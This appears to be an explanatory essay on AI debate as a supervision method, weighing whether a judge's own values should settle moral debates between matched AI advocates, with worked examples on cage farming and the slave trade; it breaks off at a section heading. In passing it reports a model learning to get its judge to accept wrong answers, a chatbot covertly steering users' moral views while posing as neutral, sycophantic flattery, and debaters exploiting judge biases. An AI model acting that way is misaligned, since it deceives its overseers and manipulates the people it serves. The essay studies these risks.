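# Is it a flaw when the judge's own values decide an AI debate?

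## How a judge's own values come to settle a debate between AI advocates

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge, usually a human, decides which made the better case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers have since tested it mostly on questions with known right answers, so that they can check whether the judge chose correctly.

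Moral questions have no answer key. If two AI systems argue opposite sides of one, and they are equally persuasive and far more persuasive than any person, their efforts may cancel out and leave the judge's existing values, or her "prior", to decide the case. On one view, people should want this from an AI system aligned with human values, since the deciding values are the human's own. On another view, it defeats the purpose of asking for help, because someone who asks for help with a moral question may doubt the very values that decide it.

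### The debate game

A person can train an AI system by showing it what to do or by approving or disapproving of what it has done. Irving and colleagues started from the problem that approval stops working once an answer has flaws too subtle for the person to spot. A second system could point out the flaws, but its criticism might also have flaws, which another critic would have to point out, and so on. Debate turns this series of criticisms into a game.

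In a debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and is told to favour whichever agent said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss, and developers train each agent to win as often as it can. After training, they can skip the debate and use only the opening answers.

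The proposal's example is a choice of holiday. Alice, one of the agents, suggests Alaska. Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply might have changed the judge's mind, and she might not have thought of any of them herself. The exchange ends when one agent no longer expects another statement to change her mind. It follows a single line through an enormous tree of possible arguments, leaving out others such as those about beaches or air fares. The idea is that when strong opponents each pick their best line, the result is evidence about the whole tree. In the same way, a novice can tell which of two Go masters is probably stronger by watching one game and counting the score.

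All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, honesty is the best strategy, because a liar always leaves the opponent something to expose. They treated the claim as an empirical question and ran a small experiment. An image classifier shown only six randomly chosen pixels of a handwritten digit identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two programs took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had named in advance, the classifier chose the true digit over the false one on 88.9% of the images.

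They were less confident about ethics. They wrote that one could easily believe debate works for pictures and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, where people would have to let arguments change moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. OpenAI's plain-language announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), includes both the hope that debate could produce value-aligned behaviour well beyond the judge's own abilities and the worry that biased judges will believe whatever they want to believe.

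Debate has since become a working training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In RLAIF, an AI judge's approval supplies the reward. The model learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers when there was no critic, and adding one kept the judge's verdicts in line with the correct answers for much longer. The researchers could check the results in mathematics, but they list value judgments and trade-offs, where nobody can check the answers, among the tasks that most need such a method.

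*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which one debater, Alice, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Her opponent, Bob, then either shows that her conclusion would fail if a few of them were slightly off, or picks one to dispute. They repeat this until the disputed piece is small enough for a human to judge directly, and the human judges only that piece. The proofs treat the human as a black box that returns yes or no, and they guarantee a correct outcome relative to those answers. With a factual question, the last piece might be whether a particular published paper supports a particular statement. With a moral question, some of the last pieces will be value judgments, such as whether giving hens room to turn around is worth a higher price for eggs, and the judge will answer those from their own values.

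### Two advocates and a moral question

In the original debate game, Irving and colleagues let the agents choose their answers, so neither has to defend a falsehood. In the case considered here, the people running the debate instead assign each AI advocate a side, which it argues whatever the merits. The two advocates are equally persuasive, and both are far more persuasive than any human.

That last assumption has moved closer to fact since 2018, though the case is still a thought experiment. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, people rated their agreement with a British policy position on a scale from 0 to 100 and were then randomly assigned to a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader. The researchers offered the most persuasive humans large cash rewards and time to prepare. Tadepalli (2026), in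 *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that the AI systems moved people about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, over nearly 20,000 conversations, but finds no sign of comparable power outside such studies. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar judgment and reserves a separate tier, above the best human persuaders, for "genuinely superhuman" persuasion. A 5-point advantage on a 100-point scale falls well short of an advocate that could talk almost anyone into almost anything.

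The advocates need to be matched in skill because, as Irving and colleagues pointed out, an agent that is much stronger than its opponent can tell lies the opponent cannot refute. Their remedy was to have one trained network play both sides. Experimenters check the match by win rate. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), a rate of 0.5 means that the judge picks each debater's answer equally often. Using the same network for both sides does not guarantee a rate of 0.5. In early runs, Kenton and colleagues saw the critic win on almost every problem by writing at length, and they had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer. Even when the two sides are equally skilled, their influence on the judge may not cancel out. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests whether rhetorical tricks give one debater an edge with human judges. For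 now, we can suppose that the advocates are matched.

### What the judge brings with her

In probability theory, a prior is the probability a person assigns to a claim before seeing new evidence. People discussing debate often use the word more broadly, to mean whatever the judge brings with them, which covers three different things.

One kind of prior is the judge's beliefs about facts, such as how much egg prices will rise if a city bans cages on farms, how many people will lose work, and how much less the hens will suffer. She may be wrong about any of these, and evidence can correct her. Experimenters usually record this kind of prior. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two statements about a scientific or technological development they believed, and how confidently, before showing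 them a debate about it.

Another is her value weights, meaning how much each consideration counts for her. Two people can agree on every fact about the farms and still disagree about the ban, because one of them cares more about the price of food. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a call for research on how people perform as judges, cites an argument by Graham and colleagues that people's political views differ because they weight fundamental moral considerations differently. The same paper cautions that values and facts do not separate cleanly. A woman who gives jobs a high weight probably has a picture of what unemployment does to a family, and that picture is partly factual. Separating the two is therefore an idealization, but we need it to ask which part of the judge decided the case.

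The verdict also depends on how far an argument of a given strength shifts the judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* contrasts a biased judge who adjusts when shown her bias with one who gladly accepts whatever reinforces it. Debate could free the first judge's verdict from bias and make the second judge's bias worse, even if both started with the same beliefs and values.

### The arithmetic of cancelling

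We can describe cancelling with a simple model. If the judge gives probability *p* to the ban being right, her odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and her log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. Log-odds of zero mean 50%, positive numbers mean she leans towards the ban, and negative numbers mean she leans against it. This scale is useful because independent pieces of evidence add up on it.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a model of debate on that property. Each debater has a pile of arguments, and each argument cites a fact. Its strength is the logarithm of a ratio: how probable that fact would be if the claim were true, over how probable it would be if the claim were false. A fact four times likelier under the claim than under its denial adds about 1.4. Each debater plays the strongest arguments in the pile until the turns run out. Write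 A for the ban and B for its rejection, and the judge ends up here:

*final log-odds = prior log-odds + push for A − push for B*

Say the judge starts at 70%, which is log-odds of 0.85. A push of +3 for the ban would take her to 98% on its own, and a push of −3 would take her to 10%. Together they cancel, and she stays at 70%. She would also stay there if each push were 8, though either alone would make her practically certain. However strong the advocates become, only the difference between their pushes moves her. A fallback verdict is one that her prior decides because the advocates' influence has cancelled out.

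Kovařík and Carey built the model for questions that have a true answer. Their judge starts with an accurate picture of how the world tends to be, and their debaters don't lie because the judge could catch and punish lies. They list manipulation and a judge with a biased prior as complications for later work. On a moral question, no frequency in the world corresponds to the 70%. It measures how inclined the judge is to say yes, which already depends on both her beliefs and how she weighs her values.

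The judge's readiness to be moved multiplies each advocate's push. If she discounts both advocates by half, each push falls to 1.5 and the two still cancel. If she discounts only the arguments against what she already thinks, which psychologists call belief bias, she ends at 0.85 + 3 − 1.5 = 2.35, and two equal advocates have moved her from 70% to 91%.

### Reasons and manipulation in the same push

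The figure of +3 lumps together everything an advocate does to the judge. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which forgoes that process and deceives them. For debate a slightly wider definition is useful. Manipulation is influence on the verdict by any route other than reasons the judge could assess, so that flattery and fatigue count along with deceit. Splitting each push accordingly gives:

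*final log-odds = prior log-odds + (reasons for A − reasons for B) + (manipulation for A − manipulation for B)*

If the manipulation cancels, only the last bracket vanishes, and the judge is left with her prior plus the net reasons. Suppose each advocate contributes 2 units of manipulation, while the reasons come to 1 for the ban and 2 against it. She finishes at 0.85 − 1 = −0.15, or 46%, so she has changed sides on the merits. She would stay at 70% only if the reasons balanced too, and we can't expect that just because the advocates are equally skilled, since one may have the better case.

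Equal totals can mislead in the other direction. Suppose the advocate for the ban supplies 1 unit of reasons and 2 of manipulation, and the opponent supplies 2 of reasons and 1 of manipulation. Both pushes total 3, so the judge stays at 70%, as if only manipulation had cancelled out. But the ban advocate's extra manipulation has cancelled the opponent's better reasons.

It is hard to tell from verdicts alone whether a judge's own values or the better reasons decided a debate. In a 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues ran repeated debates on 145 moral and opinion questions before an AI judge. The judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing, and the researchers suggest that its prior beliefs played a substantial part. They may well be right, but a side with better reasons would also keep winning whoever defended it, and the researchers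 themselves note that some positions are intrinsically easier to defend.

The same sentence can give a judge a real reason and also manipulate her. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people rated how immoral an event was from 1 to 9 and then discussed it with a chatbot, which had instructions to raise low ratings and lower high ones without saying which it was trying to do. To raise a rating, it used questions and comparisons to bring up foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and neglected alternatives. These are real considerations that participants could assess, but they could not assess the choice of which ones to mention, because the chatbot presented itself as neutral. The reported effect on moral values lasted, which suggests that an advocate can change how a judge weighs her values as well as what she believes.

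### Should the city ban cage farming?

Suppose a city is deciding whether to ban cage farming, the practice of keeping hens and other animals in small cages. A judge scores the ban's effects on food prices, jobs and animal suffering from −10 for very bad to +10 for very good. She multiplies each score by a weight for how much that effect matters to her, adds the results, and supports the ban if the total is above zero. The figures here are invented.

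Suppose two judges, Ruth and Nora, hear the debate. Ruth gives food prices a weight of 0.4, jobs 0.3 and animal suffering 0.3, while Nora gives food prices 0.5, jobs 0.4 and animal suffering 0.1. Both initially believe the ban would push up prices, eliminate a good many jobs, and make life somewhat better for the animals. They learn from the debate that farms elsewhere kept about half of the workers the judges had expected to lose their jobs, that prices rose about half as much as they had feared, and that caged hens fare worse than either of them knew. The advocate against the ban challenges each finding but cannot refute any of them.

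| | Food prices | Jobs | Animal suffering | Ruth's total | Nora's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first believed | −4 | −6 | +5 | −1.9 | −3.9 |
| After the debate | −2 | −3 | +8 | +0.7 | −1.4 |

Ruth's opening total is 0.4 × (−4) + 0.3 × (−6) + 0.3 × 5 = −1.9, so she opposes the ban. With the corrected scores, her total is 0.4 × (−2) + 0.3 × (−3) + 0.3 × 8 = +0.7, so she supports it. Her verdict changed even though her values, represented by the weights, stayed the same.

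Nora still refuses, though she took in the same facts and her total moved by 2.5, almost as far as Ruth's 2.6. Her verdict stays the same because she gives animal suffering a weight of only 0.1. While the other two scores stand, the score for animal suffering would have to exceed 22 to change her verdict, and the scale stops at 10, so nothing anyone could tell her about hens would be enough. If she raised the weight to about 0.24 and shrank the other two weights in proportion, she would be in favour on the same facts.

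An advocate could instead have manipulated either woman. An invented figure for job losses would have changed a score. The story of one ruined farmer, told for its effect, might have raised the weight Ruth gave to jobs without showing her how many farmers face ruin.

### An earlier opinion, or values applied to the facts

The claim that a judge's prior decides a debate can mean two things, and in Ruth's case they lead to opposite verdicts on cage farming, even though the judge, her values and the advocates are the same. It can mean that the advocates cancel each other out and she returns to her earlier opinion, in which case her verdict is no. It can also mean that she applies her value weights to whatever the debate has established about prices, jobs and hens, in which case her verdict is yes.

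*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* draws the same distinction between ways of wording a question. Asking people whether they prefer one option to another may give less accurate answers than asking which they prefer in light of a particular argument. The first wording gets the no that Ruth gave at the start. Even the holiday example in the original proposal works this way, since the traveller likes warm places throughout and only the facts about passports change the answer.

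Researchers who look for harmful AI influence in real conversations have had to draw a similar distinction. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can disempower people, has rules for coders to follow when a user's moral position rested on a factual misunderstanding and shifted once the facts were corrected. Coders are to treat this as appropriate correction, not as a distortion of the person's values. They are to do the same when an AI system helps someone articulate values she already held but had not fully examined. Ruth's case would count as appropriate correction under the first rule.

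Nora would too, although her verdict alone does not show it. She said no both before and after the debate, so an onlooker could not tell whether she had repeated herself or reconsidered with better information. The totals show that she reconsidered. They also show that, although she learned about prices, jobs and hens, the debate never addressed whether 0.1 is the right weight for an animal's suffering. The two views disagree about whether it should have.

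## The case that the judge's values ought to decide

Someone who thinks the judge's values ought to decide can admit that the low weight Nora gives to animal suffering went unexamined in the debate and still accept her verdict, because the weight is hers. Four arguments support this position: alignment means doing what people want, any alternative would put somebody else's values in charge, people are entitled to act on their own principles, and keeping existing values protects people from powerful persuasion. Most of the writers who made these arguments weren't discussing debate, so applying their points to a judge is a reconstruction, and some of them would reject the conclusion.

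### Doing what people want

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe alignment as getting AI systems to reliably do what humans want, with some allowance for correction by reflection. They distinguish between training a system to identify actions that humans consider good and training it to identify those that are good in some universal sense, even if most people today would disagree. They leave open whether anything is universally good, but write that, either way, this kind of good is "not yet available as a target for AI training."

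A learning system needs examples, and developers can get them by asking people which of two outcomes is better. They have no comparable way to record what is universally good. They can also train the system on books and web pages, but Irving and Askell would ideally use those only to teach it how the world is, and rely on people's answers to separate good patterns from bad.

If this is what alignment means, then once a debate has established the facts about prices, jobs and hens, the only remaining question is what the judge wants. An AI system that overrode Nora's weights to reach a better answer would fail at its task.

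The same paper includes a debate in which an advocate wins a point by citing the judge's preference. The choice is again between Alaska and Bali, but this time the advocate for Alaska objects that Bali is far too hot. The advocate for Bali doesn't dispute the heat, but replies that the traveller judging the debate prefers too hot to too cold. The first advocate then mentions Alaska's pleasant summers, and loses when the other points out that it is January. The traveller's preference, rather than any fact about Bali's climate, settles whether the heat is a reason to stay away, and nobody would call that a flaw in the debate.

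A holiday is an easy case because the judge is also the person who will take it. Nora is judging for others, including caged animals and farm workers who could lose their jobs. "What people want" could mean what the people affected want, or what everyone wants. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, reports that people in the AI community, when pressed on what "value-aligned" means, typically answer "the user's values", whereas the computer scientist Stuart Russell refers to the human race. Irving and Askell write mainly about one person's values because that problem is hard enough, but they say that groups matter too. The argument from the aim therefore supports letting human values decide. To justify using Nora's values in particular, a defender has to add that the city gave her the job of judging, much as a court gives a juror hers.

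Russell comes close to defending people's existing values as the target. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* proposes machines that respond to human values and needs, "whatever they are." Such a machine's only objective is to realize human preferences. It starts out uncertain what they are and ultimately learns about them from human behaviour. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes him denying that he wants to install "a single, idealized value system" of his own in machines. But his principles don't make a verdict final. A machine built on them would treat Nora's "no" as evidence of what she prefers, and as weaker evidence if she was tired or had misread the question.

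It may also be unclear what she wants. A research brief from the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich (IEAI, 2026) follows the philosopher Iason Gabriel in treating preferences, instructions, interests and values as different targets for alignment. Nora might prefer cheap eggs and also value kindness to animals. *The self-unalignment problem* describes a person as a set of parts that want different things, and a procedure that turns those wants into action. "What she wants" could then mean what the separate parts want, what the procedure produces, or what a better procedure would produce, one that never missed a chance to satisfy one part more without satisfying any other part less.

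A verdict is what Nora's own procedure for combining her values produces. A defender can reply that debate suits this procedure, since each advocate has a reason to raise values of hers that the other ignores. The advocate for the ban, for example, might remind her that she gave up veal years ago. Nora still combines the values herself, although debate can't guarantee that she does it well.

*A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* questions the aim of making AI do what people want. Philosophers still disagree about the nature of values and whether objective moral truths exist. If they do, an AI system should perhaps follow those truths when they conflict with what people want, which would probably happen often because many people reason badly about morality. An AI system that understood this couldn't be certain that it ought to do as humans wish.

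A commenter on that essay suggests having some systems do philosophical research, others plan on behalf of people and institutions, and others just follow instructions. An advocate in a debate belongs near the last group, since it argues an assigned side and needs no moral view of its own. That leaves the uncertainty to the judge, who can be as unsure as she likes. Irving and Askell's practical point also still holds, because nobody can grade her verdict against a standard that nobody knows how to consult. The lack of a better target is a reason to use human values for now, but it doesn't make them a good target. The reason would lapse if someone found a reliable way to learn what is right.

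### What would decide instead

Facts about prices, jobs and hens don't settle a yes-or-no question until someone weighs them. If the judge's values don't determine how to weigh them, it seems that the values of the advocates, their designers or some moral theory must. The advocates are a poor choice because they are only trying to win. The designers may never have visited the city they would be deciding for. Someone would have to choose the moral theory, such as utilitarianism, which says to do whatever produces the most wellbeing, and that person's values would then decide. This argument is a reconstruction, though Russell's refusal to install his own values in machines is in the same spirit.

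The list leaves out some options, such as giving no verdict. Irving and Askell suggest that when a question turns on a disagreement between people, an AI system can look for an action that is reasonable whoever is right, or hand the question back for more human deliberation. The city might pay farms that volunteer to remove their cages, which both Ruth and Nora could perhaps support. Failing that, Irving and Askell think doing nothing is usually a safe fallback, since that is what would have happened without a powerful AI system. They admit there are exceptions, such as a driver whose brakes have failed and who must swerve one way or the other. Delay on cage farming also favors one side, because the hens stay in their cages while the city waits, which is the result Nora voted for.

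Another option is to use more judges. Irving and Askell mention majority votes, discussion among judges and the Delphi technique, a structured way for a team to reach a forecast. They also cite Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority voting. If eleven judges vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time. That falls to about 25% if each judge has only a 40% chance. So voting can make verdicts much more accurate when judges are slightly better than chance, and much less accurate when they are slightly worse. Organizers can test which kind of judges they have on factual questions, but they have nothing to test them against when the question is how much a hen's suffering matters. A panel would still reduce the influence of one person's oddities. A defender of human values can easily accept a panel, but it weakens the claim that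 this particular judge should decide.

An AI system could also try to improve the judge's reasoning without supplying any values. *Rage against the authority machines* describes Lara and Deckers's proposal for a "Socratic" advisor with no predefined values. The advisor would supply relevant facts and point out vague concepts, inconsistent arguments and likely biases, so that users learn to reason about ethics for themselves. The user would still make the decision. But the method may not be neutral. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) argue that its emphasis on logical rigour may favour the view that moral judgments are beliefs, which can be true or false, and leave too little room for emotion.

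These additions show that the original list was incomplete, but they either postpone the decision or return it to people. A harder problem for the argument is that several people's values can shape one decision. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, consider AI tools that help someone make moral decisions by her own standards. They conclude that such a tool "cannot be fully personalized." Its designers must choose how to present the options, for example, and the order of the options affects how people reason about them. Users can't inspect most of these choices, and some designers will have an agenda.

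The same is true of debate. Somebody chose to ask whether the city should ban cages rather than whether it should require bigger ones, and somebody chose who speaks last. Debate does offer a protection that a single assistant lacks, because an advocate has every reason to object to a presentation slanted against their side. But neither advocate has a reason to raise the missing option of bigger cages. So although Nora's values can decide the question in front of her, other people's values will have helped to choose it.

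### An advisor that works from the user's principles

The argument from autonomy supports leaving the decision with the judge because people should be able to live by their own moral principles. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) develops this idea for software that would advise one person at a time. In one of its examples, a shopper wants genuinely free-range eggs but has no time to investigate the farms, so she goes by the picture on the box and may buy eggs she would object to if she knew more.

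The proposed advisor would work much like an app that finds cheap restaurants nearby, except that some of the criteria would be moral. The user says what matters to her, and the software gathers the relevant facts, compares the options, and reports which one best meets her criteria. It could also rank the others. For a strict utilitarian, it would consider only the expected utility of each option, meaning the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For someone who also holds religious or other principles, it would give expected utility the weight that person gives it. Many people couldn't state their principles, so the advisor could put a series of cases to them and work out rules from their answers.

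Its advice always has the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this." Given the corrected facts about cage farming, it would tell Ruth to support the ban and Nora to oppose it, without claiming in either case that the ban is right or wrong.

Giubilini and Savulescu present the advisor as a version of the "ideal observer" that the philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952. In Firth's theory of what moral statements mean, to call an act right is to say that an observer with certain ideal characteristics would react to it in a certain way, such as with approval. Giubilini and Savulescu give the advisor some of those characteristics and change others.

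| | Firth's ideal observer | The artificial moral advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows every non-moral fact | Gathers the facts that matter given the user's values |
| Imagination | Can picture and use all those facts at once | Processes far more information than the user could |
| Partiality | Favours no particular person or thing | The same, unless the user instructs it otherwise |
| Emotion | Has none that affect its judgment | The same, though it can advise on which emotions are appropriate |
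| Consistency | Judges like cases alike | Gives the same advice for the same criteria, facts and request |
| Other traits | Those of an ordinary person | Is software, but an ordinary person uses it |
| Standard | The same for everyone | Depends on the user |

The first and last rows are connected. Firth couldn't restrict his observer to morally relevant facts, because saying which facts those were would have assumed part of what he was trying to define. A practical advisor can't gather every fact, so it needs a test of relevance. Giubilini and Savulescu take the test from the user's values. They think this also respects her autonomy, since she still decides what counts as moral.

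One objection is that the advisor would serve a psychopath as well as a saint. Giubilini and Savulescu answer that "moral filters", set with the help of a panel of moral experts, should stop it from recommending acts such as killing or stealing. They accept that the filters would sometimes give the wrong result, as when stealing food would save someone from starvation, but think these cases are rare and that users could ignore the advisor in them. Liberal societies already impose some basic rules on everyone, whatever they believe, and leave people free within them. The reply is sensible, but it means that even with this advisor, the user's values decide only within limits that other people set. A city could similarly rule out certain verdicts before a debate began.

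Another objection is that people would reject advice that struck them as absurd or too demanding. Giubilini and Savulescu think this conflict could be useful. A user who asks for utilitarian advice might be told to give half her income to charity. She could settle on giving a third, or conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding and look for another view. Either way, she would move towards reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles, particular judgments and background beliefs fit together. Nora might have a similar experience. She values one point on jobs as much as four points of animal suffering, and she might dislike that ratio if an advisor spelled it out. Changing her values would be consistent with the argument from autonomy, provided she made the change herself.

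Giubilini and Savulescu also respond to the complaint that software without emotions can't understand morality. Emotions often stand in for calculations that people have no time to make, and they draw attention to what matters morally. Giubilini and Savulescu think software could eventually do both jobs more reliably, but they concede that it can't replace the feeling of approval a person may need before accepting advice.

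O'Neill and colleagues also acknowledge that the user judges the advice by the same principles that produced it, so if those principles are badly wrong, the advice may still look fine to her. They therefore distinguish helping a person act on her core values from helping her become more moral, and warn that the first could make someone with misguided values worse. A believer in autonomy can accept this, because the case for letting people's own values decide doesn't depend on their always choosing well. Most people don't think a neighbour's poor moral judgment entitles them to take her decisions away.

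That reply is more convincing for groceries than for laws. Nora's right to choose her own eggs doesn't obviously include a right to choose how a whole city's farms treat their hens. Her defenders' best answer is probably an analogy with voting. Democracies let citizens vote on each other's lives without first checking whether they have the right values. But democracies also count many votes, which again supports using a panel.

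Debate may respect autonomy better than the advisor would in one way. O'Neill and colleagues imagine a woman called Flora, whose grandmother has cooked her a chicken dish. Suppose that by Flora's own values she ought to eat it. If she eats it only because an AI system told her to, and doesn't see that accepting the meal shows respect for her grandmother's efforts, she has done the right thing without understanding why. Some philosophers would say she hasn't acted morally at all, and she will be no better at deciding next time. A debate judge hears reasons on both sides, and if she then decides by values she already held, she can at least explain her verdict. She might not be able to do that if a persuasive advocate had simply swayed her.

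This assumes that the judge knows her own values. Giubilini and colleagues argue that people learn about themselves partly from their own behaviour and sometimes miss what others can see. They now think that earlier advisors treated people's values as too static, and they propose one called iSAGE, a language model adapted to one person's writings and records. If a woman says that family comes first, iSAGE might point out that she has visited her parents less and less since she changed jobs. She could accept or dispute this. An advocate who tells a judge what the judge prefers, as in the holiday debate, may be offering the same kind of help. But the advocate is also arguing to win, so the judge has more reason to check the claim.

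### Protection from tailored arguments

*Wei Dai's Shortform* lists persuasion and manipulation among the dangers that AI could pose even if no AI system ever seized power. Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, has imagined software that takes a target audience and any conclusion, including a moral one, and returns the arguments that would best convince that audience. He thinks that once such software exists, people won't be able to join a discussion without risking having their values hijacked.

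Dai believes attackers would have the advantage. An attacker can check whether the target has adopted the new value, so it is fairly easy to train an AI system to succeed. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how. Dai suspects this may require solving metaphilosophy, the problem of how philosophical reasoning works and which kinds of it to trust.

A debate between matched advocates seems to avoid the problem. If their influence on Nora cancels out, she keeps the values she brought, and nobody has to sort the reasons from the tricks. In a consultancy, where a single AI system argues for one answer, nothing would offset its influence. This argument is a reconstruction based on Dai's worry.

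This protection may also lead Nora to reject a good argument about hens along with the manipulation. Her defenders can say that this is better than being open to an advocate who could convince her of anything. Similarly, someone who never signs a contract on the day the salesman calls will miss some good offers but avoid many bad ones.

Existing values may give more protection on some questions than on others. Dai suspects that human values make sense only in a limited range of situations and produce more or less random answers outside it. Nora has bought eggs all her life, but she might have no settled view to return to if the question were whether to let people remove their own capacity for grief. One reply to Dai is that a person facing something completely alien would be indifferent rather than answer at random. If so, it might be sensible to give no verdict, which brings back the option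 of waiting.

If years of advertising for cheap eggs shaped Nora's weights, a safeguard that preserves those weights also preserves the advertisers' influence. Her defenders can reply that the advertisers were human, that other people were trying to influence her in other directions, and that she had years to compare what she was told with her own experience. This doesn't show that her weights are right, but it suggests that they reflect more of her own thinking than whatever a superhuman advocate could replace them with in an afternoon.

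Wei Dai doesn't recommend falling back on existing values. He thinks dealing with disagreements over values seems to need a breakthrough in understanding how to reflect on them correctly, one convincing enough that everyone eventually accepts it. Elsewhere he has noted that people who see no need for moral development can tell their AI systems to block any message that might change their values. He can't do the same, because he thinks his own values still need work. A judge with Dai's doubts could still keep her present values as a temporary safeguard while AI persuasion is better than anyone's ability to check it, and reopen the question when she can tell a good argument from one that merely persuades her. Until then, she would have reason to prefer verdicts that a later judge could reverse.

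## The case that it preserves unexamined prejudice

A person who, like Dai, doubts her own values may ask an AI system for moral help because she doesn't want those values to decide the answer. If the debate then gives her a verdict that her values had already determined, she has only learned what she already thought. The case against fallback verdicts starts from this complaint and adds worries about how debate affects a biased judge, where human values come from, and what happens when present values become permanent.

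A prejudice here is a value or belief that the judge would give up if she examined it under conditions she accepts as fair. Nora gives little weight to animal suffering, which may or may not be a prejudice. Critics of fallback verdicts object that she leaves the debate without finding out.

### A judge of 1800

People bring moral doubts to AI systems. *Who's in Charge?* describes conversations, some more than 200 exchanges long, in which users asked a chatbot about their spending, dating, careers and substance use, and whether something was okay or they were doing the right thing. The chatbot told them what they should do without referring them to their own values, and they often adopted its moral language as their own standard. These users wanted an outside judgement, and a machine that repeated their own opinions would have been little use to them.

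To see how much prejudice a fallback verdict can preserve, suppose a Bristol merchant in 1800, with views on slavery common at the time, judges a debate on whether Britain should abolish its slave trade. Two perfectly matched AI advocates argue before him, their manipulation cancels out, and he accepts every fact that survives the debate. On the scale from −10 to +10 used for the cage-farming ban, he scores abolition at −5 for its effect on the nation's commerce and −6 for its effect on the planters' property. He gives commerce a weight of 0.6, property 0.35, and the suffering of enslaved Africans 0.05.

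He begins by scoring abolition at +4 for the Africans, which makes his total −4.9. The advocate for abolition then describes the slave ships and the plantations so fully that he raises the score to +10, the top of the scale. Although he has learned about one of the worst things people were doing anywhere in the world, his total rises by only 0.3, to −4.6. To support abolition on the same facts, he would have to raise the weight he gives the Africans from 0.05 to about 0.35 and shrink the other two weights in proportion.

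The advocate could attack the weight directly, for instance by citing the Golden Rule. But many defenders of slavery accepted the Golden Rule and disputed only what it required of them, and an equally skilled opponent would give the merchant that answer.

A defender of fallback verdicts can reply that people ask for help for many reasons. Ruth wanted to know what a ban on cages would do. The debate changed her verdict, and it didn't fail her by leaving her values unchanged. The argument from purpose applies only to someone who doubts her weights, and the merchant doesn't doubt his. The chatbot users' example also gives the critic reason for caution, because they seem to have exchanged their own unexamined standards for a machine's.

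### Debate as an amplifier

Debate may do worse than leave the merchant's values unchanged. Irving and Askell warn that if a judge gladly accepts whatever reinforces his bias, the debates could become more biased. The advocates train to win, so they learn whatever persuades the judge. If he welcomes misleading evidence that suits him and won't listen to explanations of why it is wrong, training will favour misleading evidence. This can happen even if no advocate intends to deceive. Irving and Askell's example is a system that learns to put policy arguments in coded racial language because they sound more convincing that way.

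The merchant's bias would shape the case for abolition too. An advocate trained to win him over might say little about Africans and a lot about British sailors who die on the voyage. That could lead him to the right verdict without changing his prejudice.

Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier that adds to a strong judge's reasoning and removes some of her biases, but magnifies the biases of a weak judge. If this is right, there should be a threshold of ability above which debate works and below which it fails. To use invented numbers, suppose each debate leaves one judge with 70% of her previous bias and another with 130%. After five debates, the first has about 17% of her original bias, and the second has about 3.7 times hers.

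"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" calls the threshold model, in which debate works if judges are good enough, "only intuition", and gives reasons it might fail. There could be a very wide middle range of judges for whom debate neither clearly works nor clearly fails. The threshold could also vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. The paper leaves open whether most people are above or below the threshold.

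One experiment offers some evidence for the mechanism. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people considered a conflict with someone else and read an AI reply that either flattered them or didn't. Flattery raised their ratings of how right they were by 2.04 points on the study's scale and lowered their ratings of how likely they were to repair things by 1.45 points. They also rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to use the AI again. A judge with the same preferences would reward advocates for flattery. But these people heard from one AI system at a time, while a debate opponent has a good reason to point out the flattery.

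Pointing out a prejudice may help only if the judge is ashamed of it. Irving and Askell cite an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, each randomly assigned a white-sounding or African American-sounding name. The name alone significantly changed the chance of a reply. Irving and Askell suggest adding a few steps of debate, since an argument against a candidate based on their name might look obviously racist and put off at least some judges. This relies on judges who already think racism is wrong, and the merchant would see nothing to be embarrassed about.

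People who want the judge's own values to decide should also worry that a debate could amplify his bias, because the verdict would then no longer reflect the values he started with.

### Where the values came from

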